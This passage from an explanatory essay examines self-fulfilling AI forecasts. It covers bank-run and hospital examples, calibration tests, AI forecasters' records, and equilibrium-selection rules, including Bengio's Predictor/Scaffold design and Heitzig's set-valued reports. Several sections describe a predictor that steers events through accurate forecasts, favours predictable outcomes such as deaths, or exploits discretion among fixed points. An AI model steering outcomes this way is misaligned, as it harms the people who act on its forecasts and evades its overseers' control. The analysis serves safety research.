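A forecast of 90% is accurate only because depositors take it seriously. Suppose the newspaper has printed 10% for years and suddenly prints 90%. If half the depositors assume it is a misprint and behave as before, the probability of a run might end up midway between the two forecasts, at 50%. The new forecast would then be wrong by 40 points, although it would have been right if everyone had believed it.

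The newspaper could avoid this by raising its figure slowly enough for readers to keep believing it. As the figure rose from 10% to 90%, the real probability would stay within 5.4 points of the printed one. Trust earned by a good record therefore helps to keep a forecast where it is, but it also lets a forecaster move the outcome a long way in small steps.

When the audience is sceptical, the baseline can determine which accurate forecast gets made. If the probability of a run moves only halfway from the baseline towards f(p), the only accurate forecast is 16.8% with the earlier baseline of 20%, but about 82% with a baseline of 80%. For a given baseline, any search that finds an accurate forecast will then find the same one, whatever its starting forecast, random seed or method.

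### Experiments with trained models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained predictors in a setting with several known accurate forecasts and recorded which one they reached. The closest is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which trained four language models to predict their own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so an accurate self-prediction has to match what the model does afterwards.

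Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's tendency to agree in 40 categories left out of training. Gemma's behaviour moved by only 0.051 on average. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its new behaviour and 0.94 with its old behaviour, so it nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Llama's behaviour moved by 0.269, and its predictions correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old behaviour.

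Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes its behaviour before training. Their correlations don't clearly support this, since its predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour than with its old. But correlation doesn't measure errors in the overall level, so the predictions could still be out of date. One round from a single starting version of each model also can't show whether another start would have led to a different fixed point.

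More than one forecast could be accurate in the simulated markets of Saxena and colleagues, where some language models settled at a price of 60 and others produced bubbles. But the models were already trained when they entered these markets. The results therefore show which forecasts the models brought about together, not which ones they would learn to make if trained on outcomes their own forecasts had influenced.

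## How an accurate forecast can bring about a disaster

Suppose a small-town hospital is short of money, and a trusted forecaster announces that it will probably close within three years. Nurses take jobs elsewhere, lenders refuse to renew its loans, and the hospital closes. If the forecaster had announced that it would probably survive, the nurses and lenders would have stayed and the hospital would have survived, so that forecast would have been accurate too.

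The general argument has four steps:

1. A public forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. This condition compares the forecast with the outcome, and nothing in it depends on whether people want the outcome.
2. If many people trust a forecaster and act on its announcements, several different forecasts may satisfy the condition.
3. Some of those forecasts may describe terrible outcomes.
4. A forecaster that aims only at accuracy has no reason to avoid the terrible ones, and if one comes true, the record shows only a correct forecast.

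The number of accurate forecasts can grow very quickly with the number of things a forecaster predicts. Suppose a newspaper covers 20 banks that each follow the bank-run map and don't affect one another. Each bank has three accurate forecasts, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, accurate sets of forecasts. Only one of these gives every bank its lowest probability of a run. An AI system that answers in sentences has many more possible outputs, and the reasons it gives may suggest actions that its readers hadn't considered. This makes it more plausible that some accurate output would be catastrophic, but doesn't prove it.

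A looser standard of accuracy doesn't help, because more forecasts meet it. If the newspaper accepted errors of up to six percentage points, it could print any probability above about 2% for each bank.

An investigator may not find the problem in the records afterwards either. Perdomo points out that when a predictor passes the right tests, the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the probabilities it stated. The investigator could easily conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no events, passing a suitable set of tests makes a predictor performatively stable, so comparing it with the alternatives on the data it produced would not show that any of them was better. To learn whether the hospital could have survived, the investigator would need a similar hospital that received a different forecast.

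### Selling shares because of a forecast

In the stock-market example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, developers ask a model for the price of a share a year from now and use its answer to decide whether to buy or sell. If the model predicts a fall, its prediction can start a sell-off that causes the fall.

Investors sell even though they would all prefer the price not to fall. Suppose the share trades at $100, the model forecasts $60, and an investor with 100 shares can still sell them at $90. If everyone else sells, the investor loses $1,000 by selling now and $4,000 by holding on. Holding on wouldn't stop the fall, because 100 shares are a tiny part of the market. Each investor therefore does better by selling, although all of them would have done better if the model had forecast $100 and they had believed it. The nurses at the hospital face the same choice.

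*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers forecasts that people like. Even if nobody would carry out a plan that was forecast to end in catastrophe, an accurate forecast would only have to look good to the people who read it. The paper questions whether people can judge complex, unfamiliar situations far in the future, so a predictor that searches for accurate forecasts could find one that readers welcome and later regret.

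The paper's most alarming suggestion is that a predictor might favour predictable outcomes, including ones in which people die, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Unlike in the stock-market example, the predictor would have to prefer some accurate forecasts to others, as it would if its score rewarded influence. It is unclear whether a model trained on historical data would take its influence into account. The data contain no cases in which the model's forecast changed the outcome, and none in which it should have changed the outcome but didn't, so training gives the model no reason either to consider its influence or to ignore it.

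### A predictor that passes the tests and explains nothing

Perdomo shows that accurate forecasts can also be bad by a purely statistical standard. He uses the response map mentioned earlier, in which forecasts up to and including 50% are one percentage point below the real probability and higher forecasts are one point above it. His predictor tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and the slightly higher 50% + α.

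As with the earlier coin toss between 49% and 51%, the error that a test with continuous weights can detect shrinks to zero as α does. The predictor therefore passes the test, but its forecasts are useless. The event happens about half the time, and the predictor always forecasts about 50%. Its average squared error is about 0.25, as large as the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of the variation.

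Announcing 0% every time would have given the event a 1% chance, and announcing 100% would have given it a 99% chance. Either forecast would have reduced the squared error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a predictor can pass the tests and still have the largest possible loss.

This is very slightly wrong, because always announcing 49% or always 51% gives a squared error of 0.2501. The more important error is in the claim about the tests. Under the theorem, a single predictor can pass every continuous test as closely as desired, but the proof works only if the tests are chosen before α. Once α is fixed, a continuous test's weight can still change steeply between the two announcements, and such a test can detect an error of up to 0.01 if its weights lie between −1 and 1.

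Even with the correction, calibration is an inadequate standard. Every forecast in this example is exactly one percentage point from the real probability, so no test with weights in that range can find an error larger than 0.01. A forecaster can be that close every time and still have almost the worst possible squared error.

### Poor prediction is not the same as harm

Squared error measures how far forecasts are from outcomes and doesn't account for the harm those outcomes cause. Suppose the event in Perdomo's example is a bank run.

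| Announcement | Probability of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% or slightly more, chosen by a coin toss | about 50% | about 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Predicting certain disaster can have the same squared error as predicting certain safety, and both have much lower error than tossing a coin. A developer who replaced a coin-tossing predictor with one that had the lowest error might double the number of bank runs. Perdomo doesn't recommend this, and argues that people who build predictors should reconsider what the predictions are for. He notes that a loss function can reward particular outcomes instead of accuracy.

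A predictor can also explain none of the variation in outcomes and do no harm. An example is someone who announces a 50% chance of heads before the referee's coin toss at each football match.

### A single accurate forecast can still be harmful

One objection is that most forecasts have little influence. If raising the forecast by one point always raises the outcome by less than a point, at most one forecast is accurate, so the forecaster can't settle on a worse accurate forecast over a better one. This is a good reply to the hospital example, but it doesn't show that the one accurate forecast is safe.

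Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, and each percentage point of risk that the newspaper announces adds s points to that chance. The only accurate forecast is 10%/(1 − s), which is 20% if s is 0.5 and 50% if s is 0.8. In the second case, printing the accurate forecast makes a run five times as likely as printing nothing. Announcing 0% would be wrong by ten points but would leave the risk at 10%.

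When a forecast has slightly more influence on the outcome, the accurate forecast may have nothing to do with what would have happened without one. If a painting always sells for $1,000 more than the auction house's estimate, up to the $5 million limit on what anyone could pay, the only accurate estimate is $5 million, whether the painting would have sold for $500 or $500,000 without an estimate.

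Forecasts usually have much less influence than this. If s is 0.1, the accurate forecast is about 11%, so publishing it does little harm. The objection is therefore convincing for forecasters with few followers, but less so as their audience grows.

### Whether people would resist

People often try to prevent what a forecaster predicts. If a forecaster predicts that a town's hospital will close, and the residents respond by raising enough money to save it, the forecast is wrong. Resistance like this can make many forecasts of terrible outcomes inaccurate.

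The response map f already includes everything people do after hearing a forecast, including their efforts to resist it. A forecast of disaster that satisfies f(p) = p comes true despite those efforts. Resistance can make such forecasts rarer, but a forecaster that looks for accurate forecasts will find the ones that remain.

A forecaster judged by accuracy also has a reason not to issue the most useful warnings. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) discusses a teacher who warns students that they will fail. If the students then study and pass, the warnings look false, and a teacher who gives too many of them gets a reputation for false alarms. Levmore adds that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to defeat or fulfil itself, so nobody can safely count on people acting to prevent the predicted outcome.

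Some people will disbelieve a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he kept supporting it. He reasoned that AI forecasters were probably not good at such unusual questions, but admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his views.

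If the treaty's supporters had believed the forecasts and given up, they would have made a treaty less likely and the forecasts more accurate. They avoided this by not believing the forecasts, but that also means they can't benefit when the forecasters are right. Their disbelief may not last, because a forecaster with a good record becomes harder to dismiss.

### Whether rival forecasters would help

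Competition discourages inaccurate forecasts, but a rival can't easily gain by contradicting a forecast that is coming true. Suppose nearly all depositors read a newspaper that forecasts a 90% chance of a run at each bank, and hardly anyone reads its competitor. About 90% of the banks then suffer runs, so the competitor must also forecast 90% to be accurate. If it forecasts 10%, it looks incompetent, even though 10% would have been accurate if depositors had believed it.

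Rivals may also agree because they use similar methods. Alexander asked the same two AI forecasters, made by the start-ups FutureSearch and Preseen, whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave chances of 7% and 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5% to 10%. Forecasts are unlikely to have much effect on how many people catch colds, so this agreement is mildly reassuring. On a question where forecasts do affect the outcome, similar agreement could strengthen a harmful forecast.

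Published market prices also make forecasts more alike. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters and gives them a price from a prediction market or similar platform for some questions. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and after correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that beat the prices they received. Copying the price is therefore a hard strategy to beat. If the price is itself self-fulfilling, forecasters who copy it help keep it where it is.

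Competition can still reduce the danger by dividing the audience, so that no single forecaster has much influence. This protection disappears if the forecasters all publish the same number, because their audiences then respond as a single audience would.

### Whether the bad forecast is reachable

The worst of the bank's three accurate forecasts, 90%, is stable, so instability doesn't protect the depositors from it. Even if a harmful forecast is unstable, a predictor can reach it by calculating an accurate forecast from a model of its audience, as Newton's method did for the bank's unstable forecast of 60%. The forecaster needs to make the forecast only once to cause a single disaster, so it doesn't matter that later revisions would move away from it.

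A much better objection is that there may be no accurate forecast that would bring about a disaster. An announcement can't make an asteroid hit the Earth, and many other disasters would require money, equipment or cooperation that no forecast could supply. The fixed-point theorems don't imply that any of the accurate forecasts would bring about a disaster, and nobody has measured a real audience's response well enough to show that one would.

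The argument concludes only that a test of accuracy wouldn't rule out a terrible forecast that makes itself come true, so it doesn't need to show that people would respond strongly enough for this to happen. But anyone who claims that the danger is large does need evidence of that. People are more likely to respond that strongly to a forecast of a bank run than to a forecast of human extinction.

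### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

AI forecasters now have records good enough that people could reasonably listen to them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The comparison depends on extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the result, objecting that some questions meant to be about real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled with standard databases.

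Contests on the forecasting website Metaculus also suggest that the best people and the best AI systems are close in skill. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

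These results mostly measure skill at private prediction, because the contestants' forecasts are rarely likely to affect the events. A forecaster with a large audience also needs to know what will happen if it announces a particular number. That is a conditional question, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander they expected gradual improvement. Current systems may therefore be poor at calculating a self-consistent forecast in advance, but a system that keeps updating on the results of its announcements could reach one without calculating it.

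Few people seem to rely on specialised AI forecasters so far. In July 2026 Alexander knew of only one open to the public. It answered his question about colds in five minutes for about $8. He estimated that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Use of AI forecasters could grow quickly at that price.

AI forecasts can also reach the public through prediction markets. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trading on that scale probably moved some prices, but the profits don't show by how much, or whether anyone who saw those prices then changed the events being predicted.

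### The lack of a documented case

There appears to be no documented case of a modern AI forecaster causing a harmful public event by predicting it. The closest examples involve older, simpler systems that score individuals. Critics of automated credit scoring argue that a low score can cause the financial trouble it is meant to predict. This is plausible, but to prove it for a particular borrower, we would have to know whether that borrower would have repaid the loan with a better score.

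The lack of a known case is good evidence that AI forecasts haven't yet caused disasters too large to miss. We can infer much less from it about smaller harms, or about what would happen if far more people acted on these forecasts. A harmful self-fulfilling forecast would also count as a success in the forecaster's records. Researchers could detect one by giving different forecasts to similar audiences at random, as Rothschild and Malhotra did with reported support for policies. But it would be irresponsible to test forecasts of bank runs this way, because announcing a 90% chance of a run at randomly chosen banks could cause some of them to fail.

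## Rules for choosing among accurate forecasts

When several forecasts would each be accurate if made, a forecaster needs something besides accuracy to choose between them. Game theorists face a similar problem because many games have several equilibria. If the players believe a forecast of any one equilibrium, no player gains by deviating from it.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Suppose a bank has two depositors. Withdrawing pays 0.6 whatever the other does. Staying pays 1 if the other also stays and nothing if the other withdraws. Both staying is an equilibrium, and so is both withdrawing.

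A forecaster announces a probability p that each depositor will withdraw, and each depositor believes this about the other. Staying then pays 1 − p on average, so both stay if p is below 40% and both withdraw if it is above. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are therefore both accurate. At exactly 40%, the depositors are indifferent between staying and withdrawing, and the forecast is accurate only if each happens to withdraw with that probability.

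In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One of them, payoff dominance, favours one equilibrium over another if every player gets more in it, so it favours the forecast that both will stay.

Risk dominance depends on what players lose by switching alone. A depositor loses 0.4 by switching to withdrawal when both would otherwise stay, and 0.6 by switching to staying when both would otherwise withdraw. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. That product is 0.16 if both stay and 0.36 if both withdraw, so risk dominance favours the forecast that both will withdraw. A simpler test gives the same result in symmetric games like this one. A depositor who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw expects 0.5 from staying and 0.6 from withdrawing.

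Risk dominance indicates how much people can doubt a forecast and still have it come true. Suppose each depositor thinks the other might do the opposite of what was forecast. The forecast that both will stay fails once they put the chance of this above 40%, while the forecast that both will withdraw holds until the chance reaches 60%. A widely trusted forecaster can therefore safely announce that both will stay, because depositors who believe the forecast won't doubt each other enough to withdraw, but a forecaster whom few people believe is more likely to be right if they predict withdrawals.

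Both criteria require the players' payoffs, which the response map doesn't contain. The formula for the newspaper's bank gives the probability of a run after each announcement, but not what depositors gain or lose. Even with the payoffs, the criteria may not select a forecast. Each of the two supermarket chains would rather be the one that opens, so neither accurate forecast is better for both, and the game is too symmetric for risk dominance to favor either one.

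People sometimes coordinate on an option because it stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. When he asked people in the 1950s where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. A public forecast can also be a focal point. If a trusted forecaster announces that the first supermarket will open, both chains have a reason to expect it. But announcing that the second will open would have worked equally well, so focal points help to explain why an audience follows a forecast, but they don't help the forecaster choose which one to make.

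### Global games

Both depositors in the example know exactly what withdrawing pays, and each knows that the other knows. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty about payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. They called games with this kind of uncertainty global games.

Suppose withdrawing pays θ, which could be anything from below 0 to above 1, and each of the two depositors has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it. A depositor withdraws if their estimate is well above 1 and stays if it is well below 0, regardless of what the other does.

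A depositor whose estimate is about 1 knows that the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least a 50% chance that the other withdraws. Staying then pays at most about 0.5, so the depositor withdraws. A depositor with a slightly lower estimate can work this out, so they also see at least a 50% chance of the other withdrawing, and they withdraw too. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates, down to 0.5. A matching argument starting from 0 shows that depositors with estimates below 0.5 stay.

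When θ is 0.6 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.05, both depositors therefore withdraw. This is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme proved that small private errors lead to it in two-player games with two actions under fairly general conditions. If depositors reason like this, the forecaster has no choice to make. Simply announcing that both will stay gives them no information about θ, so they still withdraw and the forecast is wrong.

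Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the theory to currency attacks in 1998, and later studied what happens when people also have public information. Each depositor knows that the other has seen a published estimate of θ, which is not true of a private one. If the published estimate is precise enough, both rely on it heavily. A depositor with an unusually high private estimate then expects the other's overall estimate to be lower, closer to the published figure, so the step that relied on a 50% chance no longer works.

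For example, suppose all errors are normally distributed, private estimates have a standard error of 0.05, and the published estimate is 0.6. If the published estimate has a standard error of 0.2, there is one equilibrium, in which depositors withdraw when their overall estimate is above about 0.44. If its standard error is 0.05, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs close to 0, about 0.62 and close to 1. With the lowest cutoff both depositors almost certainly withdraw, and with the highest both almost certainly stay. A forecaster who publishes a more precise estimate of the payoffs can therefore create several possible accurate forecasts where private uncertainty would otherwise have resulted in only one.

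### A Predictor and a Scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for AI forecasters that leaves the choice of forecast to a part of the system separate from the Predictor. The Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. The Scaffold, the code surrounding the Predictor, decides which answer to release, if any.

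The Scaffold can find self-consistent forecasts by querying the Predictor for an event's probability after each possible announcement. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the Predictor's calibration on fixed data or a lower predicted probability of a harmful event the designers specify. In the newspaper example, where the harmful event is a bank run, choosing the lower probability of harm selects the 10% forecast. If no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one closest to the probability predicted after its announcement.

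An example in the paper shows why it matters who chooses among accurate forecasts. An object moves one step left or right at a time, and the probability of a step to the right equals the announced probability, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A forecaster could announce 75% whenever the object was left of a target and 25% whenever it was right of it. Each forecast would be accurate, and the object would drift towards the target by an average of half a step per move.

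Bengio and colleagues show that a Predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't steer the object to a target on one side, though it could still steer the object to the centre. They require the training process to respect symmetries like this one, but don't require this of every Predictor it produces. The requirement is meant to keep training from favouring Predictors that steer events.

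The lower-harm rule makes the choice explicit, but its quality depends on how well the designers define harm and how well the Predictor estimates it. A rule that counted only bank runs as harm would choose the 10% forecast even if the bank were insolvent and depositors would be wise to leave. The Scaffold also has to find the accurate forecasts before it can compare them, and finding one with a preferred property can be much harder than finding one without that requirement.

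The separation also weakens if the developers later add observed outcomes to the data for a new Predictor, as the design allows. That Predictor will then learn from events that the Scaffold's earlier choices helped cause.

### Withholding the forecast

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It does so if releasing the forecast would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, relative to withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

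In the earlier bank example, the baseline is 10% and the only accurate forecast is 20%. Publishing that forecast raises the odds of a run from 1/9 to 1/4, an increase of about 0.81 in log-odds. A Scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

Limiting the effect of each release doesn't limit their total effect. If ten forecasts each raised the log-odds of the same run by 0.4, and their effects added up, each would meet the limit, but together they would raise the run's probability from 10% to about 86%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and set a separate limit for the whole system, but leave open how to divide it among individual forecasts.

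People may treat a missing forecast as bad news, as they did when the basketball coach declined to predict the result. The Scaffold's comparison can account for this if the Predictor correctly predicts how readers will react to it. But Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and say that cases where it has its own risks need a separate analysis.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a stricter restraint, using a predictor only where there is a single accurate forecast and it is desirable. This would avoid having to choose among accurate forecasts, but the user would have to know the response map well enough to rule out others.

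### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig objects that any rule for picking one accurate forecast gives an AI system discretion, which a capable system could learn to exploit. People could avoid the choice by asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer, but Heitzig replies that once somebody has read the answer, it describes a situation that no longer holds. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead.

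His example is a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are self-consistent, and the baseline is 40%. Repeatedly revising the forecast would move it toward 10% or 90% but away from 80%.

Let f(C) be the probability of success after the system reports the set C. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C would still leave the system with a choice to make. The set containing only 10% meets this requirement, as does the set containing only 90%, and no smaller set lies inside both. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% also meets it, but reporting that set would give the founder no information.

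Heitzig therefore considers readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears a set may settle on any part of it and act as if that part had been the whole answer. His operator F collects the results of all these possible readings:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

A set of probabilities C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that narrowing the report C to any of its subsets leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from narrowing the report to some subset. One of these subsets is the empty set, which Heitzig treats as a refusal to answer, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline probability.

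Enlarging C adds subsets, so F(C) cannot shrink, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest strongly self-consistent set. Heitzig calls this set the least fixed point and wants the system to report it, which leaves the system nothing to choose. The result also doesn't depend on whether the founder asks about success or failure. With a scoring rule, the wording of the question could change which single forecast was rewarded most.

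### The start-up's two answers

To calculate the answer, Heitzig has to make an assumption about how people react to sets. In his example, they respond to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles them and moves the probability of success towards 40%.

The search starts with the empty set, and each step applies F to the previous result. The first step gives only the baseline, 40%. Announcing 40% leads to about 31%, so the second step gives 31% and 40%. The third step adds about 23%, from announcing 31% alone, and 27%, from announcing both 31% and 40%. The search continues downwards and ends with every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It never reaches 80% or 90%, because the baseline is in the basin of attraction of the 10% forecast.

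Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. In the example, this set runs from 10% to 90%.

By Heitzig's formula, the start-up has about a 22% chance of success after the least answer and 41% after the even-handed one. Each probability lies within the set that produces it, so accuracy doesn't favour either rule. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between them is a real decision. His proposal removes the AI system's discretion, but the system's designer can still nearly double the start-up's chance of success by choosing the even-handed rule over the least one.

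### From the baseline to an equilibrium

An answer full of gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version in which every answer must be an interval. It has a simple form under three conditions, where g(p) is the probability that follows when the system announces the single number p:

- g is continuous.
- g never falls as p rises.
- Announcing a set never leads to a probability outside the range of g over that set. Heitzig calls this the no-overshoot condition.

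He proves that the least interval then runs from the baseline to the accurate forecast that plain revision reaches from it. The search starts at the baseline a, then adds g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. Because g never falls, these values move in one direction and converge to an accurate forecast p*. The reactions to forecasts between a and p* also lie between a and p*, so this interval is self-consistent. Any other self-consistent interval must contain a and every later value, so none is smaller.

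For the newspaper's bank, with a baseline of 20%, the interval is 10% to 20% if readers satisfy the no-overshoot condition. During a crisis with a baseline of 65%, it is 65% to 90%. A small change in the baseline can shift the interval substantially, since a baseline of 59% gives 10% to 59%, while 61% gives 61% to 90%.

The start-up's least answer has gaps because the unrestricted version allows sets that aren't intervals. As Heitzig notes elsewhere in the paper, that version can give a list of separate points even when all three conditions hold. The theorem doesn't cover the start-up, because the start-up's response breaks the no-overshoot condition, and Heitzig attributes the gaps to this. But his formula breaks the condition only for ranges that lie entirely above 90%, which the search from 40% never reaches. If we require an interval, the start-up's least answer is 10% to 40%, as the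 theorem would give.

### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to the newspaper's bank with a baseline of 20%. For the intervals, it assumes the no-overshoot condition.

| Rule | Who or what settles the answer | What the forecaster must know | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff or risk dominance | The depositors' payoffs | The payoffs and the equilibria | Depends on the payoffs |
| Lower predicted harm | The designers' definition of harm | The accurate forecasts and the harm after each | 10% |
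| Least interval | The baseline | The baseline and how readers react to ranges | 10% to 20% |
| Even-handed interval | The accurate forecasts and the baseline | As for the least interval, plus every accurate forecast | 10% to 90% |
| Withholding | The designers' threshold | What happens with and without a forecast | None |

Sets usually require much more knowledge of the audience than single forecasts. If forecasts are whole percentages, there are 101 possible single forecasts, 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets. When the interval theorem applies, the forecaster needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. But checking the no-overshoot condition requires knowing how people react to ranges. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to reports nobody has made.

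Sets are also less informative, even when only one forecast is accurate. For the bank with a baseline of 10%, that forecast is 20%. Readers given that number would know exactly how likely a run was, but Heitzig's rule would report 10% to 20%. The single forecast seems clearly better in cases like this. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem, the interval shrinks to a single number only if the baseline is already self-consistent, as it is when forecasts have no influence.

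None of the rules can make readers trust a forecast. If the newspaper's readers are as sceptical as in the earlier example, the probability of a run moves only halfway from the baseline towards f(p). With a crisis baseline of 65%, the only accurate forecast is then about 66%, so the lower-harm rule has no safer one to choose.

A report that gives a set of probabilities can stay accurate if readers narrow the set down, but can be wrong if they reject it. If the start-up's investors are told the chance is 10% to 40% but still believe it is 90% and act on that, the real chance is 90% and the report is wrong. If they are told 10% to 90%, they can settle on 90% without making the report wrong. The investors then make the choice that the system avoided, and a newspaper could make it for them by printing only the top of the range.
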